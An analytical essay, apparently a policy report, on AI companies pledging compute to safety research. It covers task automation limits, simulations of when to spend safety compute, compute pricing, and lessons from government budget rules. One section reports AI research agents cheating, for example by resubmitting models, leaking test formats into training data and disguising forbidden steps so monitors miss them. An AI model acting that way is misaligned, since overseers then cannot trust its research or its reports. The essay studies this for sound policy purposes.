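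In this model, the simple formula holds only if AI can do a share of tasks at least as large as its share of the total labour. The b = 0.1 row of the table therefore requires AI that can do at least 49 percent of safety research tasks, and the b = 1 row requires at least 88 percent. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026), but leading a piece of work is not the same as being able to do a task, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

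If AI can do fewer tasks than the formula requires, people concentrate on the tasks it can't do, and those tasks limit total labour. However cheap AI labour becomes, total labour can't exceed H(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − s)), where H is the labour of the human staff, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s measures how easily more output on one task makes up for less on another. If s is 0.5, AI that can do half of the tasks can raise total labour to at most four times that of the human staff alone, and AI that can do 90 percent of them can raise it to at most 100 times.

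Suppose that b is 1 but AI can do only half of the safety team's tasks. With 16 units of compute, the best split gives an output of 5.1 instead of 8.5, and a marginal product of 0.115 instead of 0.5. Quadrupling compute again raises output to 7.0, close to its ceiling of 8, and the marginal product drops to 0.014. At the recent growth rate of OpenAI's fleet, the recovery would be over within a year unless AI learned to do more of the tasks, and making it cheaper to run would not help much.

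For AI research in general, Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving quickly and that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of simulations. The capability estimate relies on the length of software and research tasks that models complete half the time. That length has doubled every four to seven months. These tasks have known human completion times and clear criteria for success. Much safety research is different, so capability could easily be the tighter constraint there. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

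### Choosing problems and checking results

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with and testing ideas to designing evaluations on which a high score indicates safer behaviour. People may have to do much of this work for some time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that design benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents are not good enough at locating where another agent has cheated, so a company can't rely on them alone to do the checking.

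Supervision takes time even when an agent does the research. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent ten weeks designing AI models, using about 2,400 chip-hours. About 90 percent of the time went on training models or waiting for chips. During active phases, a person had to spend one to two hours a day watching for breakdowns and getting the agent moving again. At that rate, someone with an eight-hour day could look after four to eight agents, and 50 safety researchers could look after 200 to 400, if they did nothing else. This estimate excludes the time needed to judge whether the agents' conclusions are right.

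As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which cites Amdahl's law. By this law, if checking takes up a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go at most ten times as fast. AI may speed up safety research less than coding because programmers can often test whether code works, while nobody has an equally good test for whether a model would deceive its users in a situation that hasn't come up yet.

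Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method before seeing any results, so that people could follow it and the agent couldn't change its explanation afterwards. AI monitors then compared the description with the code. But Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify if developers train them only to get high scores.

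Slow experiments are another reason safety research may gain less. The agents in the later Anthropic trial could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour on one chip. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Existing benchmarks can't show whether this is happening, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measurements that would help, such as how researchers divide their time.

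### Safety research by a model that may be unsafe

An AI researcher could also produce safety work that looks good but is wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed that AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden step so that the monitor would miss it. None of these attempts is among the reported methods. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might have tampered with the scoring.

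Errors could be dangerous even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which developers gradually hand over alignment research to AI agents and rely on their findings to decide whether the next generation is safe. Where people can't reliably judge the work, some mistakes will go unnoticed. Agents with the same training and the same underlying model are likely to share those mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Developers could end up with a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe.

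Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make errors and share biases, but they expect errors in automated research to be harder to find. Using teams of AI agents may make matters worse, since a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

These problems lower the useful value of b. Part of the remedy is automated monitoring. At the 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reported for its own monitoring, a unit of compute would yield about a sixth less AI labour. The other part, human checking, is more limiting because it uses staff time, which is already scarce. If the company can accept only what its staff have checked themselves, AI labour can't grow much faster than the staff, however many chips the pledge provides. A company could relax that rule if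 it had good evidence that its AI researchers were trustworthy, but producing such evidence is one of the main jobs of safety research.

### A pledge that is harder to keep

Better AI researchers also make compute more valuable in capabilities work. In the earlier comparison where neither the safety team nor the capabilities team hires, moving one unit of compute to capabilities in the third year adds about 0.007 units of capabilities research. If b is 1 for both teams, the same move adds 0.5 units, about 72 times as much.

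The safety team's loss grows by the same factor, so the best division of compute may not have changed. But the company earns money from better models and has to keep up with competitors, while much of the harm from neglected safety research would fall on other people. Managers therefore become more tempted to take the pledged chips as the good those chips could do increases.

If AI helps more with capabilities than with safety, the company has another argument for moving chips from safety to capabilities. Suppose that b is 1 for both teams, but AI can do only half of the safety tasks and nearly all of the capabilities tasks. One more chip then adds more than four times as much to capabilities research as to safety research. The company could reasonably say that its safety team can't use the compute as well, even though each safety chip would add about seventeen times as much research as it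 did before the company had AI researchers.

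## Simulations: when to spend a fixed share as capabilities grow

If a company's compute doubles every six months and safety work always gets the same percentage, the safety team receives 14 percent of its eighteen-month total of chip-hours in the first six months and 57 percent in the last six. A fixed share therefore postpones most safety compute, even if nobody at the company decided to wait. Waiting makes sense if AI researchers will soon get much more out of each chip, but it is harmful if safety findings are most useful early.

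Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, simulates this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The paper models a single AI company that has to divide its growing compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If nobody intervenes, this takes 18 months, during which the company's compute grows eightfold. Capabilities research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. IFP, a US think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying that those companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, the scenario's starting point is near.

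Capabilities advance in proportion to the square root of the compute used for capabilities research. Better models also speed up that research, so that by the end it goes ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. As a result, the first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which starts at zero. If s is safety's share of all compute, the stock grows each month by

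q × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

where q is the productivity of safety research, set at 0.086. (Gan calls it σ, which here stands for the elasticity of substitution.) Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the share only doubles it.

The risk of catastrophe at any moment is the danger from the models multiplied by e^(−S), where S is safety knowledge. Gan counts both the danger of having a model of a given capability and the danger of training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion and, in the main version, never goes out of date. If the company spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, it learns enough in about eight months to halve the risk from every later model.

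### What early spending gains

Gan then lets a regulator raise the safety share by taking compute from customers. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Capabilities research keeps its 50 percent of compute, so every model arrives on the same date as before.

Without the extra safety compute, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The largest constant safety share within the limit is 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability to 57.7 percent. A company that instead gives safety 25.8 percent for about the first 12 months, then 5 percent, lowers it to 52.1 percent at the same cost to customers. The best schedule with twelve steps lowers it to 51.0 percent. Increasing the safety share accounts for 17 of the total 24 percentage point reduction, and better timing accounts for nearly 7.

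The two-step schedule achieves this with about 5 percent fewer chip-hours than the constant share. It uses 80 percent of its chip-hours by the switch, compared with 44 percent under the constant share.

Gan derives the reason from a simple balance. At the best split, moving a little compute from customers to safety must gain as much as it loses. With the square roots in the model, this means that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should be proportional to

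(A × q / v)²

A is the total risk still ahead, and v is the value to customers of a given share of the company's compute. A falls as the dangerous period passes, while v rises because the same share contains more chips every month and those chips run better models. If q stays constant, growth in compute alone should lower the ratio by at least 10.5 percent a month, after discounting.

The twelve-step schedule starts with more than a third of all compute going to safety and drops to 5 percent by about month 15. A fixed-stock pledge of a third of the company's initial chips would follow a similar path, since those chips would be about 6 percent of the total by then. In Gan's main scenario, a large fixed stock delivered at once might therefore work better than a constant percentage.

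These probabilities are based on a worked example and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from the example, which appears in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing AI development. In the example, a strict safety regime cuts the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses q so that the pause gives the same 40 percent. Safety research is productive in the simulation because the forecasters behind the example judged that extra time would help a great deal. If the regime cut the risk only to 50 percent, the best schedule would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51.

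The starting risk matters less for timing. Gan also runs the scenario with a starting risk of 25 percent, which the best schedule lowers to 14 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. At those levels, early spending still beats a constant share, but by about one percentage point or less.

### Choosing a percentage in advance

A company that makes a pledge has to choose a share before it knows how well safety research will work. To test how much this ignorance raises risk, Gan compares 13 scenarios. In some, safety research is much less productive than expected, in others its findings lose value as models improve, and in others danger continues after the 18 months. The regulator must choose one set of constant shares for all 13, and Gan measures how much higher the risk is in each scenario than under the best constant shares for that scenario.

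In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capabilities, the extra risk is at most 0.15 percentage points. The regulator knows in advance which safety shares customers can afford, and the largest of these is nearly always close to the best. This supports announcing a percentage without waiting for better evidence about safety research. But the exercise compares constant shares only with each other, so the 0.15 points exclude the nearly 7 points lost by failing to spend early. And if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, even a well-chosen share lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent.

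A regulator can set a larger safety share when safety work also advances capabilities. In three of Gan's versions, compute for safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same compute in capabilities research. Extra safety work then brings better models to customers sooner, which partly makes up for the compute they lost. A regulator unaware of this spillover would choose too small a share, leaving the risk up to 5.9 points too high.

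The best percentage for a company's pledge therefore depends on what its safety team works on. Safety research with large spillovers into capabilities costs the company less, so managers filling a quota have a reason to prefer it. But this research also brings more dangerous models sooner.

### A model without researchers

Gan's equations contain compute, capabilities and knowledge, but no human researchers. AI research labour appears only indirectly, in the tenfold speed-up of capabilities research. The main version does not speed up safety research, although AI systems can do some of that work too.

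Without a limit on staff, the simulation can't produce surplus compute, because another chip always adds to safety knowledge, though by less than the one before. The square root in the learning formula follows from a Cobb-Douglas function (σ = 1) in which compute and staff have equal weights and the staff doesn't grow. If compute and staff are complements, returns fall faster.

The amount of safety compute doesn't matter in the main version either, only its share. A safety team with 5 percent of the company's compute learns no faster in month 18 than in month 1, despite having eight times as many chips. This assumption would be right for a team whose experiments must grow with the largest models. For other teams, it understates what a fixed share provides later and exaggerates the case for early spending, because the company learns as much from one percent of its compute at the start as at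 the end, with an eighth as many chips.

The table shows how the probability of catastrophe changes with different assumptions about learning. In the early schedule, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute for about 12 months and then 5 percent. In the late schedule, it gets 5 percent for about 12 months and then 21.4 percent. Both take as much from customers as a constant 14.8 percent share would. Gan reports the first three results in the top row. Most of the other results are approximate and use the same equations with a different schedule or learning rule. "Fixed staff" means that the team doesn't grow, that 5 percent of the initial compute is a sensible amount for a team of its size, and that σ is 0.5 in the half of learning that needs compute.

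| How safety research works | Constant 5% | Constant 14.8% | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's main version | 75% | 58% | 52% | 69% |
| Learning depends on the amount of compute | 59% | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| Fixed staff, experiments grow with total compute | 75% | 63% | 63% | 71% |
| Fixed staff, experiments stay the same size | 65% | 57% | 56% | 64% |
| Productivity rises tenfold | 82% | 69% | 69% | 74% |
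| Productivity rises tenfold, half of knowledge fades | 90% | 81% | 82% | 84% |

If learning depends on the amount of compute, the early schedule still beats the constant share, but by about 4 points instead of nearly 6. A constant share does far more good than in the main version, because the team benefits as the company's fleet grows.

Early spending loses most of its advantage if the staff doesn't grow. When experiments must grow with total compute, the early schedule is only 0.3 points better than the constant share, because the team has five times the chips it was set up to use but can't direct five times as many experiments. A gentler schedule might do somewhat better, but a company that wants to spend heavily on safety early would gain more by recruiting researchers first.

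The case against holding the safety share constant while total compute grows is clearest when experiments stay the same size, because the fixed staff then has surplus compute by the end of the period. With a constant 14.8 percent share, one more chip in month 18 adds about a fortieth as much to safety knowledge as one more chip in month 1. The company could cut the share to 5 percent after a year, as in the early schedule, and end up with slightly less risk and more compute for customers when their demand is highest.

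### When waiting pays

One reason to spend late is that AI systems may by then be able to do much of the alignment research. *AI for AI safety* discusses strategies that rely on this, without requiring radical progress by human researchers first. A company that expects such systems within a year might prefer to save its safety budget until they arrive. Later models could also do the most harm, and researchers can't study them yet. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that research on future problems may produce safeguards that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. It therefore defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence, provided that safety research speeds up along with capabilities.

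In the equations, q rises as AI researchers improve. For the best ratio of safety to customer compute to rise over time, q must grow faster than the value of compute to customers, which means at least 5.5 percent a month. If q rises smoothly with capabilities, it must also grow more than 3.16-fold over the whole period. Even then, the fall in the remaining risk could outweigh the rise in q.

The table includes a case in which the productivity of safety research rises tenfold, as it does for capabilities research. Productivity starts at about half of Gan's value, so that spending a constant 5 percent produces the same total knowledge as before. The early schedule is no longer better than the constant share, but the late schedule is still 5 points worse than either. Productivity is highest in the last few months, when little time remains and the company has already taken much of the risk.

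Waiting looks better if early findings also become obsolete. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, examines a 12-month pause in which capabilities research stops and its compute goes to safety. In the main version, the best time to start is immediately, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. This remains the best time even if safety productivity triples over the period. If half of the early knowledge loses its value by the end, the best time to start moves to month 2, but the delay brings almost no gain.

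Waiting makes a real difference only when productivity triples and half of the knowledge fades. The best time to start is then month 9, and the pause cuts the risk by 48 points instead of 45. If the company starts after about month 17, even a short pause of this kind raises the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge has little left to protect.

These results are about a pause rather than a fixed share, but the same two conditions weaken the case for spending safety compute early. In the last row of the table, the constant share does best, though it beats the early schedule by only about one point. A company that doesn't know whether its findings will last could reasonably keep the share constant as a compromise.

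Whether findings last depends on the research. A method for catching AIs that cheat when doing research might remain useful for several generations of models, but a list of prompts that defeat one model's safeguards could be worthless after the next release. Early work on checking AI-generated research has another advantage that Gan's equations leave out. Without reliable checks, q may never rise, or may seem to rise while the real stock of knowledge doesn't.

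A company can't store runtime safety compute. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety work needs large amounts of compute ahead of time, while other work, such as better monitoring, needs it when models are in use. A company that wants to concentrate safety research in the early months should therefore apply the declining percentage to research alone and budget compute for monitoring separately.

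Late spending also requires a company to keep its promise when breaking it is most tempting. Gan assumes that the company follows whatever rule the regulator sets, but under the late schedule managers would have to quadruple the safety share just as capabilities research is fastest and customers value compute most. OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed most of the compute to arrive in the fourth year, but the team disbanded in the first year. If the later compute had only a 50% chance of arriving, its expected benefit would be half as large, and spending early would look better even if the case for waiting were otherwise strong.

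### If compute gets cheaper

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but falling compute prices also influence how much companies spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that compete to build the best system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its odds of winning, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone.

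If a company uses X_s units of compute for safety and X_p for performance, its safety is proportional to

X_s^α / X_p^(θβ)

Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. If total compute grows by a factor of c and the split between safety and performance stays fixed, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). It rises only if α is greater than θβ.

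If α and β are both 0.5 and the company quadruples its compute for both purposes, safety rises by 41 percent when θ is 0.5 but falls by 29 percent when θ is 1.5. In the second case, the company would have to increase its safety compute eightfold to keep safety where it was. With θ that high, a company that spends a constant percentage of its compute on safety can become less safe every year, even as its safety compute grows.

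Jensen and colleagues find the same condition when they let the companies choose how to divide their compute. If competitors are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only when α exceeds θβ. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove the result in general. They also note that how safety scales with compute has been studied far less than how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence whether the condition holds.

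This model also treats compute as the only input, because companies can respond to a price change more easily by buying chips than by hiring. But for a safety team with a fixed staff, α isn't constant. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a 1 percent increase in compute initially raises the team's output by 0.5 percent. After the team's compute has grown sixteenfold, the same increase raises output by only 0.06 percent. If β is still 0.5 because the capabilities team kept hiring, cheaper compute then improves safety only if θ is below about 0.12. Falling chip prices can therefore start to reduce safety once the safety team has more compute than its staff can use well.

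In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because a company would have to show results to get the cheaper chips.

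## Evidence from budget rules in other fields

Gan's simulations assume that a company follows whatever rule a regulator sets. Governments have decades of records of how organisations respond when they must spend a set amount on a set purpose. None of these records concerns AI safety, but they cover many agencies, firms and scientists, while only a few AI developers have ever reported a safety budget.

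### Budgets that expire

Most US federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by September 30, the end of their financial year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much in the last week as in an average week before it. The 2013 version of the paper describes the data as 14.6 million contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The rush is greatest for things an agency can buy at any time. Agencies committed 29 percent of their construction spending in the last week, but less than 1 percent of their fuel spending, because the law stops them from paying for next year's fuel in advance. A former purchasing officer on the West Coast said that every September 30 at 9 p.m. he got a call from the East Coast asking whether he could use leftover money in the three hours before midnight.

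A rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since staff can plan for it. To measure quality, Liebman and Mahoney used government scores for 686 large information technology (IT) projects with a total budget of $130 billion. The scores combine cost, timeliness and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower score, depending on which other differences between projects the analysis controlled for. Of the money committed in that week, 49 percent went to projects in the bottom two of five score bands, compared with 9 percent in the rest of the year. If every project counts equally, the figures are 11 and 6 percent, so a few very large, low-scoring projects account for much of the gap.

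The low scores come from the officers' assessments, since cost and punctuality alone show no clear difference. The gap was about as large for officers who had joined the agency recently as for those who had been there longer, which suggests that officers weren't marking projects down because they remembered the rush in which they started. It also remained when Liebman and Mahoney compared projects from the same purchasing office, so it doesn't simply reflect bad offices leaving their projects until September.

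Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Spending and Government Waste*, found no obvious signs that year-end purchases are worse, although they say better data or methods might give a clearer answer. The IT result is therefore good evidence about large, complicated projects and weaker evidence about government purchases in general. Most safety experiments probably resemble the IT projects more than routine purchases such as office chairs.

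Liebman and Mahoney explain the pattern with a model that could also describe a safety team. Suppose a team has 2 units of compute for the year, and using x units in one half of the year produces α√x of research. Here α measures how good the team's ideas are, and in each half it is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If α is 1 in the first half, the team does best to use only 0.4 units and save 1.6 in case its ideas are better in the second. If α is 1 again, the team uses all 1.6 units anyway, because unused compute expires at the end of the year. The last chip-hour of the year then adds half as much research as the last one used before midyear. The deadline causes this waste even though the team makes the best choice available to it in each half.

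Since 1992, the US Department of Justice has had permission to carry over some unspent money and use it for IT and similar projects. It spent 3.4 percent of its IT money in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1 percent at other agencies. On everything else it spent 9.3 percent in that week, slightly more than the 8.5 percent elsewhere, so the low IT figure doesn't just reflect a better-organised department. It is much less certain that carrying money over also improved quality, because only one of the department's 15 projects in the data began in the last week. That project had the department's highest score.

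Using a simulation based on the federal data, Liebman and Mahoney estimate that with unlimited carry-over, Congress could cut an agency's budget by 13 percent and still get the same value. Letting agencies use leftover money for one more month would achieve 41 percent of this gain, and four more months would achieve 90 percent. However, if Congress subtracts an agency's savings from its next budget, the agency has no reason to save. Similarly, a safety team that hands back idle chips in one quarter and gets a smaller allocation in the next would soon learn to use all its chips, whether or not it needs them.

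Chip-hours can't be saved like money, but a company can lend the safety team's hours to another team and return the same number later, much as Ai2 does with its budgets of chip time. Returning them is easier when the fleet is growing. If the fleet quadruples within a year, hours that were 5 percent of this year's compute are only 1.25 percent of next year's. Safety researchers who work on small models would lose little by waiting, but a team that needs near-frontier experiments would lose a lot. Those experiments would have grown along with the fleet, so the returned hours would cover only a quarter as many.

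### Reaching a threshold

A spending threshold affects how people label their spending. In China, firms can qualify for a lower tax rate if their R&D spending reaches a set percentage of sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied manufacturers' tax returns from before and after a 2008 reform in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*. Before the reform, the threshold was 5 percent, and reaching it could cut a firm's tax rate from 33 to 15 percent. Afterwards, the standard rate was 25 percent, and the threshold for the 15 percent rate was 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large firms.

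This gives firms just below the line a very strong incentive to reach it. Suppose a medium-sized firm has sales of 100 million yuan and taxable profits of 10 million, and spends 3.9 percent of its sales on R&D. Spending another 100,000 yuan on R&D would bring it to 4 percent and save it about 1 million yuan in tax.

Many firms reported R&D at or just above the threshold. From the size of this cluster, Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that the tax cut raised reported R&D in 2011 by 25 percent at large firms, 17 percent at medium-sized firms and 10 percent at small ones. To find out how much of the increase was real, they used the fact that Chinese accounting treats R&D as an administrative expense. Firms' other administrative expenses dropped sharply relative to sales at the threshold, so some firms had evidently relabeled ordinary office costs as R&D.

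Chen, Liu and colleagues then fitted a model of firms' choices to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 percent of all reported R&D was relabelled. If firms relabelled only to reach the threshold, the relabelled share of the increase in reported R&D was higher. The estimate depends on the model, but the tax returns show the drop in office costs directly.

The threshold also produced real research, so relabelling alone doesn't make such a rule worthless. Chen, Liu and colleagues find that a tax credit for every yuan of R&D gets more research for the money than a threshold when relabelling is difficult. A threshold may do better if relabelling is easy, because the authorities can concentrate their audits on the firms that apply for the lower rate. But a larger tax cut or a lower threshold attracts more firms that have little use for R&D and a strong motive to relabel.

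An AI developer that has pledged 20 percent of its compute to safety and reaches 18 percent is in a similar position to the firm at 3.9 percent. The Chinese firms relabelled expenses from neighbouring categories as R&D. They could hardly report spending that never happened, because the tax authorities had their suppliers' invoices. A developer would also find it hard to claim chips it doesn't have, but easy to reclassify borderline work as safety. An auditor could look for the same pattern as in the tax returns: a rise in safety compute that matches a fall in a neighbouring category, while the staff carry on with the same work.

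A quarter of Chinese R&D was relabelled, but that figure is not a reliable estimate for pledged safety compute. A voluntary pledge brings no tax cut, so the motive to relabel is weaker. But relabelling is also easier, because tax inspectors usually don't check pledges and no accounting standard defines safety work. The evidence from China can't show which difference matters more.

### When the money goes into pay

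If a government spends more on research but the number of scientists hardly changes, laboratories compete for the same people and some of the money goes into higher salaries. How much depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, the percentage by which the number of scientists rises when pay rises by 1 percent. When spending on salaries rises by a small percentage, a share 1/(1 + e) of the increase goes into higher pay and the rest into hiring more scientists. That share is two thirds when e is 0.5 and a quarter when e is 3.

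In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) tested this using survey data on the pay of US scientists and engineers. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and government R&D spending raised them significantly, especially for specialists in defence-related fields, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. According to the column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, pay did not rise in the same way for civil, chemical and mining engineers, who did little defence work. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concludes that standard estimates of how much research government money produces may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, when the estimate for a programme is 100 units of additional research, the true figure would be between 67 and 77.

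Firms without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research. Similarly, an AI developer might keep its pledge by hiring safety researchers from universities, non-profits and government institutes. Its safety team would grow, but the total number of people working on safety might not.

Later studies of other countries also find an effect on pay but disagree about its size. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004, when a government scheme paid a share of their researchers' wages. When that share rose by 10 percent, wages rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run.

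Subsidies can increase R&D spending just by raising researchers' pay. *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2010) avoids this problem by counting researchers instead of money, in 25 developed countries between 1980 and 2005. When tax breaks made researchers 10 percent cheaper to employ, businesses employed about 3 percent more of them, so the money didn't all go into pay. A 10 percent increase in grants and government contracts raised the number of researchers by 0.8 percent in the same year and had no long-run effect. Thomson and Jensen couldn't observe how good the researchers were, so they would have missed any benefit from higher pay attracting better people.

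They also found that when taxes made research equipment 10 percent more expensive relative to researchers, businesses employed about 2 percent more researchers a year later. This suggests that equipment can replace researchers to some extent. But the result is barely statistically significant, and the equipment ranged from microscopes to machine tools, so the finding hardly helps to choose between the estimates of σ for compute.

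A research programme can be well worth funding even if a third of its money goes to higher pay. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied what followed major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies after the Second World War, and estimated returns of 140 to 210 percent on non-defence R&D. Goolsbee's clearest effects were in defence-related fields, so the two studies partly cover different scientists.

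A percentage of chip-hours can't be spent on higher salaries in this way, but the same problem arises when the company hires people to use the chips. There are few experienced safety researchers, which suggests a low e in the short run, but e would be higher if capabilities researchers could switch to safety. Government R&D also affects a whole national labour market, whereas one company can hire from its competitors without changing pay very much. Goolsbee's finding would be more relevant if several developers made large safety commitments at the same time.

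### Doubling a research budget in five years

The annual budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Congress then almost stopped increasing it, and by 2007 inflation in research costs had cut its real value by 11 percent from the 2004 peak. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes what happened to the scientists. The table adds up the paper's figures for the NIH's standard grants, each of which funds one scientist and a team.

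| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

While the budget nearly doubled, the number of these grants rose by only 19 percent and applications rose by 21 percent, so an applicant's chances were no better in 2003 than in 1998. The budget then stopped growing, but applications kept rising. By 2006, the NIH was awarding fewer of these grants than before the doubling, even though its budget in dollars was about twice as large. Applicants also had to try more often. In 1998, 61 percent of successful newcomers won with their original proposal, but by 2007 only 28 percent did.

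Much of the harm fell on young scientists. Laboratories expanded by hiring postdocs, recent doctorates in temporary research jobs, while the number of scientists who led laboratories barely changed in one set of data. Other data that Freeman and Van Reenen cite show a smaller gap, with postdocs in biology up by 18 percent and senior life-science faculty up by 13 percent. Permanent jobs were also scarce before the doubling. About three quarters of postdocs found academic posts in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected at most 20 to 30 percent of the additional postdocs of the 2000s to find one.

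When a hiring boom ends, job openings fall sharply even without budget cuts. Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 new ones a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 200 a year for five years, its annual hiring rises from 250 to 290. Once it reaches 2,000, it needs only 100 new scientists a year to stay that size. Openings fall by almost two thirds in one year, just as the students whom the boom attracted finish their training.

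Fast growth is also disruptive in itself. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened each year, adding five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while adding one a year for five years causes 5 in total. They therefore recommend moving steadily toward a target share of national income instead of suddenly doubling the budget. Sampat's *Doubling Down* (2023) points out that annual budgets made the NIH's problem worse by putting the agency under pressure to hand out the money quickly.

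The doubling of the NIH budget had no obvious effect on the number of papers published. Freeman and Van Reenen cite a finding that the number of biomedical papers from US laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much scientists published, though the difference was larger for younger ones. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence about grants that only just got funded, but it mostly predates the doubling and can't measure the value of the average grant. Many of the scientists who missed out presumably also found other money. Nobody knows how many papers the same laboratories would have published without the doubling, or whether the papers got better, so the evidence that it wasted money is much weaker than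 the evidence that it disrupted careers.

A safety team could cope with such a surge in compute far more easily. With the right scheduling software, a company can give the team four times as many chips overnight and take them back a week later. Chips don't need training as new researchers do, and taking them away doesn't end anyone's career. The NIH's experience is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a sudden increase in safety compute, except for the earlier point that existing staff may not be able to use it all.

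It is a better guide to hiring. New safety researchers need supervision, and they can't change fields as quickly as chips can be reassigned. A company that hired in proportion to compute would also hire fewer researchers when its chip purchases slowed. If its safety staff had been doubling every year and then stopped growing, with 5 percent leaving each year, openings would fall by about 90 percent.

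## Comparing pledges stated in compute, headcount and spending

A pledge does some good if it changes what a company does and the change produces more safety research. A pledge can meet one of these conditions without the other. If a company fulfills its pledge by giving its safety team thousands of chips that nobody can use, the pledge has changed what the company does but produced no research. If the company pledges to hire three safety researchers when it was already going to hire five, the new staff may do excellent work, but the company would have hired them anyway. Stating a pledge in people or dollars instead of chips affects whether it meets each condition.

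### One company after two years

Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and 200 researchers. A unit of compute costs $1 million a year, and so does a researcher. The company devotes a fifth of each to safety, so 40 safety researchers share 20 units. With σ = 0.5, the production function from earlier gives their research output as

F = 2KL/(K + L)

where K is their compute in multiples of 20 units and L is their number in multiples of 40 people. Both start at 1, so F is also 1.

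Two years later, the company has 900 units of compute and 300 researchers. The price of a unit of compute has fallen 30 percent a year to $0.49 million, while pay has stayed the same. The research budget has grown from $300 million to $741 million.

| Pledge | Safety compute (units) | Safety researchers | Yearly cost | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of compute, no hiring | 180 | 40 | $128 million | 1.8 |
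| 20% of researchers, no extra compute | 20 | 60 | $70 million | 1.2 |
| 20% of both | 180 | 60 | $148 million | 2.6 |
| 20% of spending, free hiring | about 100 | about 99 | $148 million | 3.3 |
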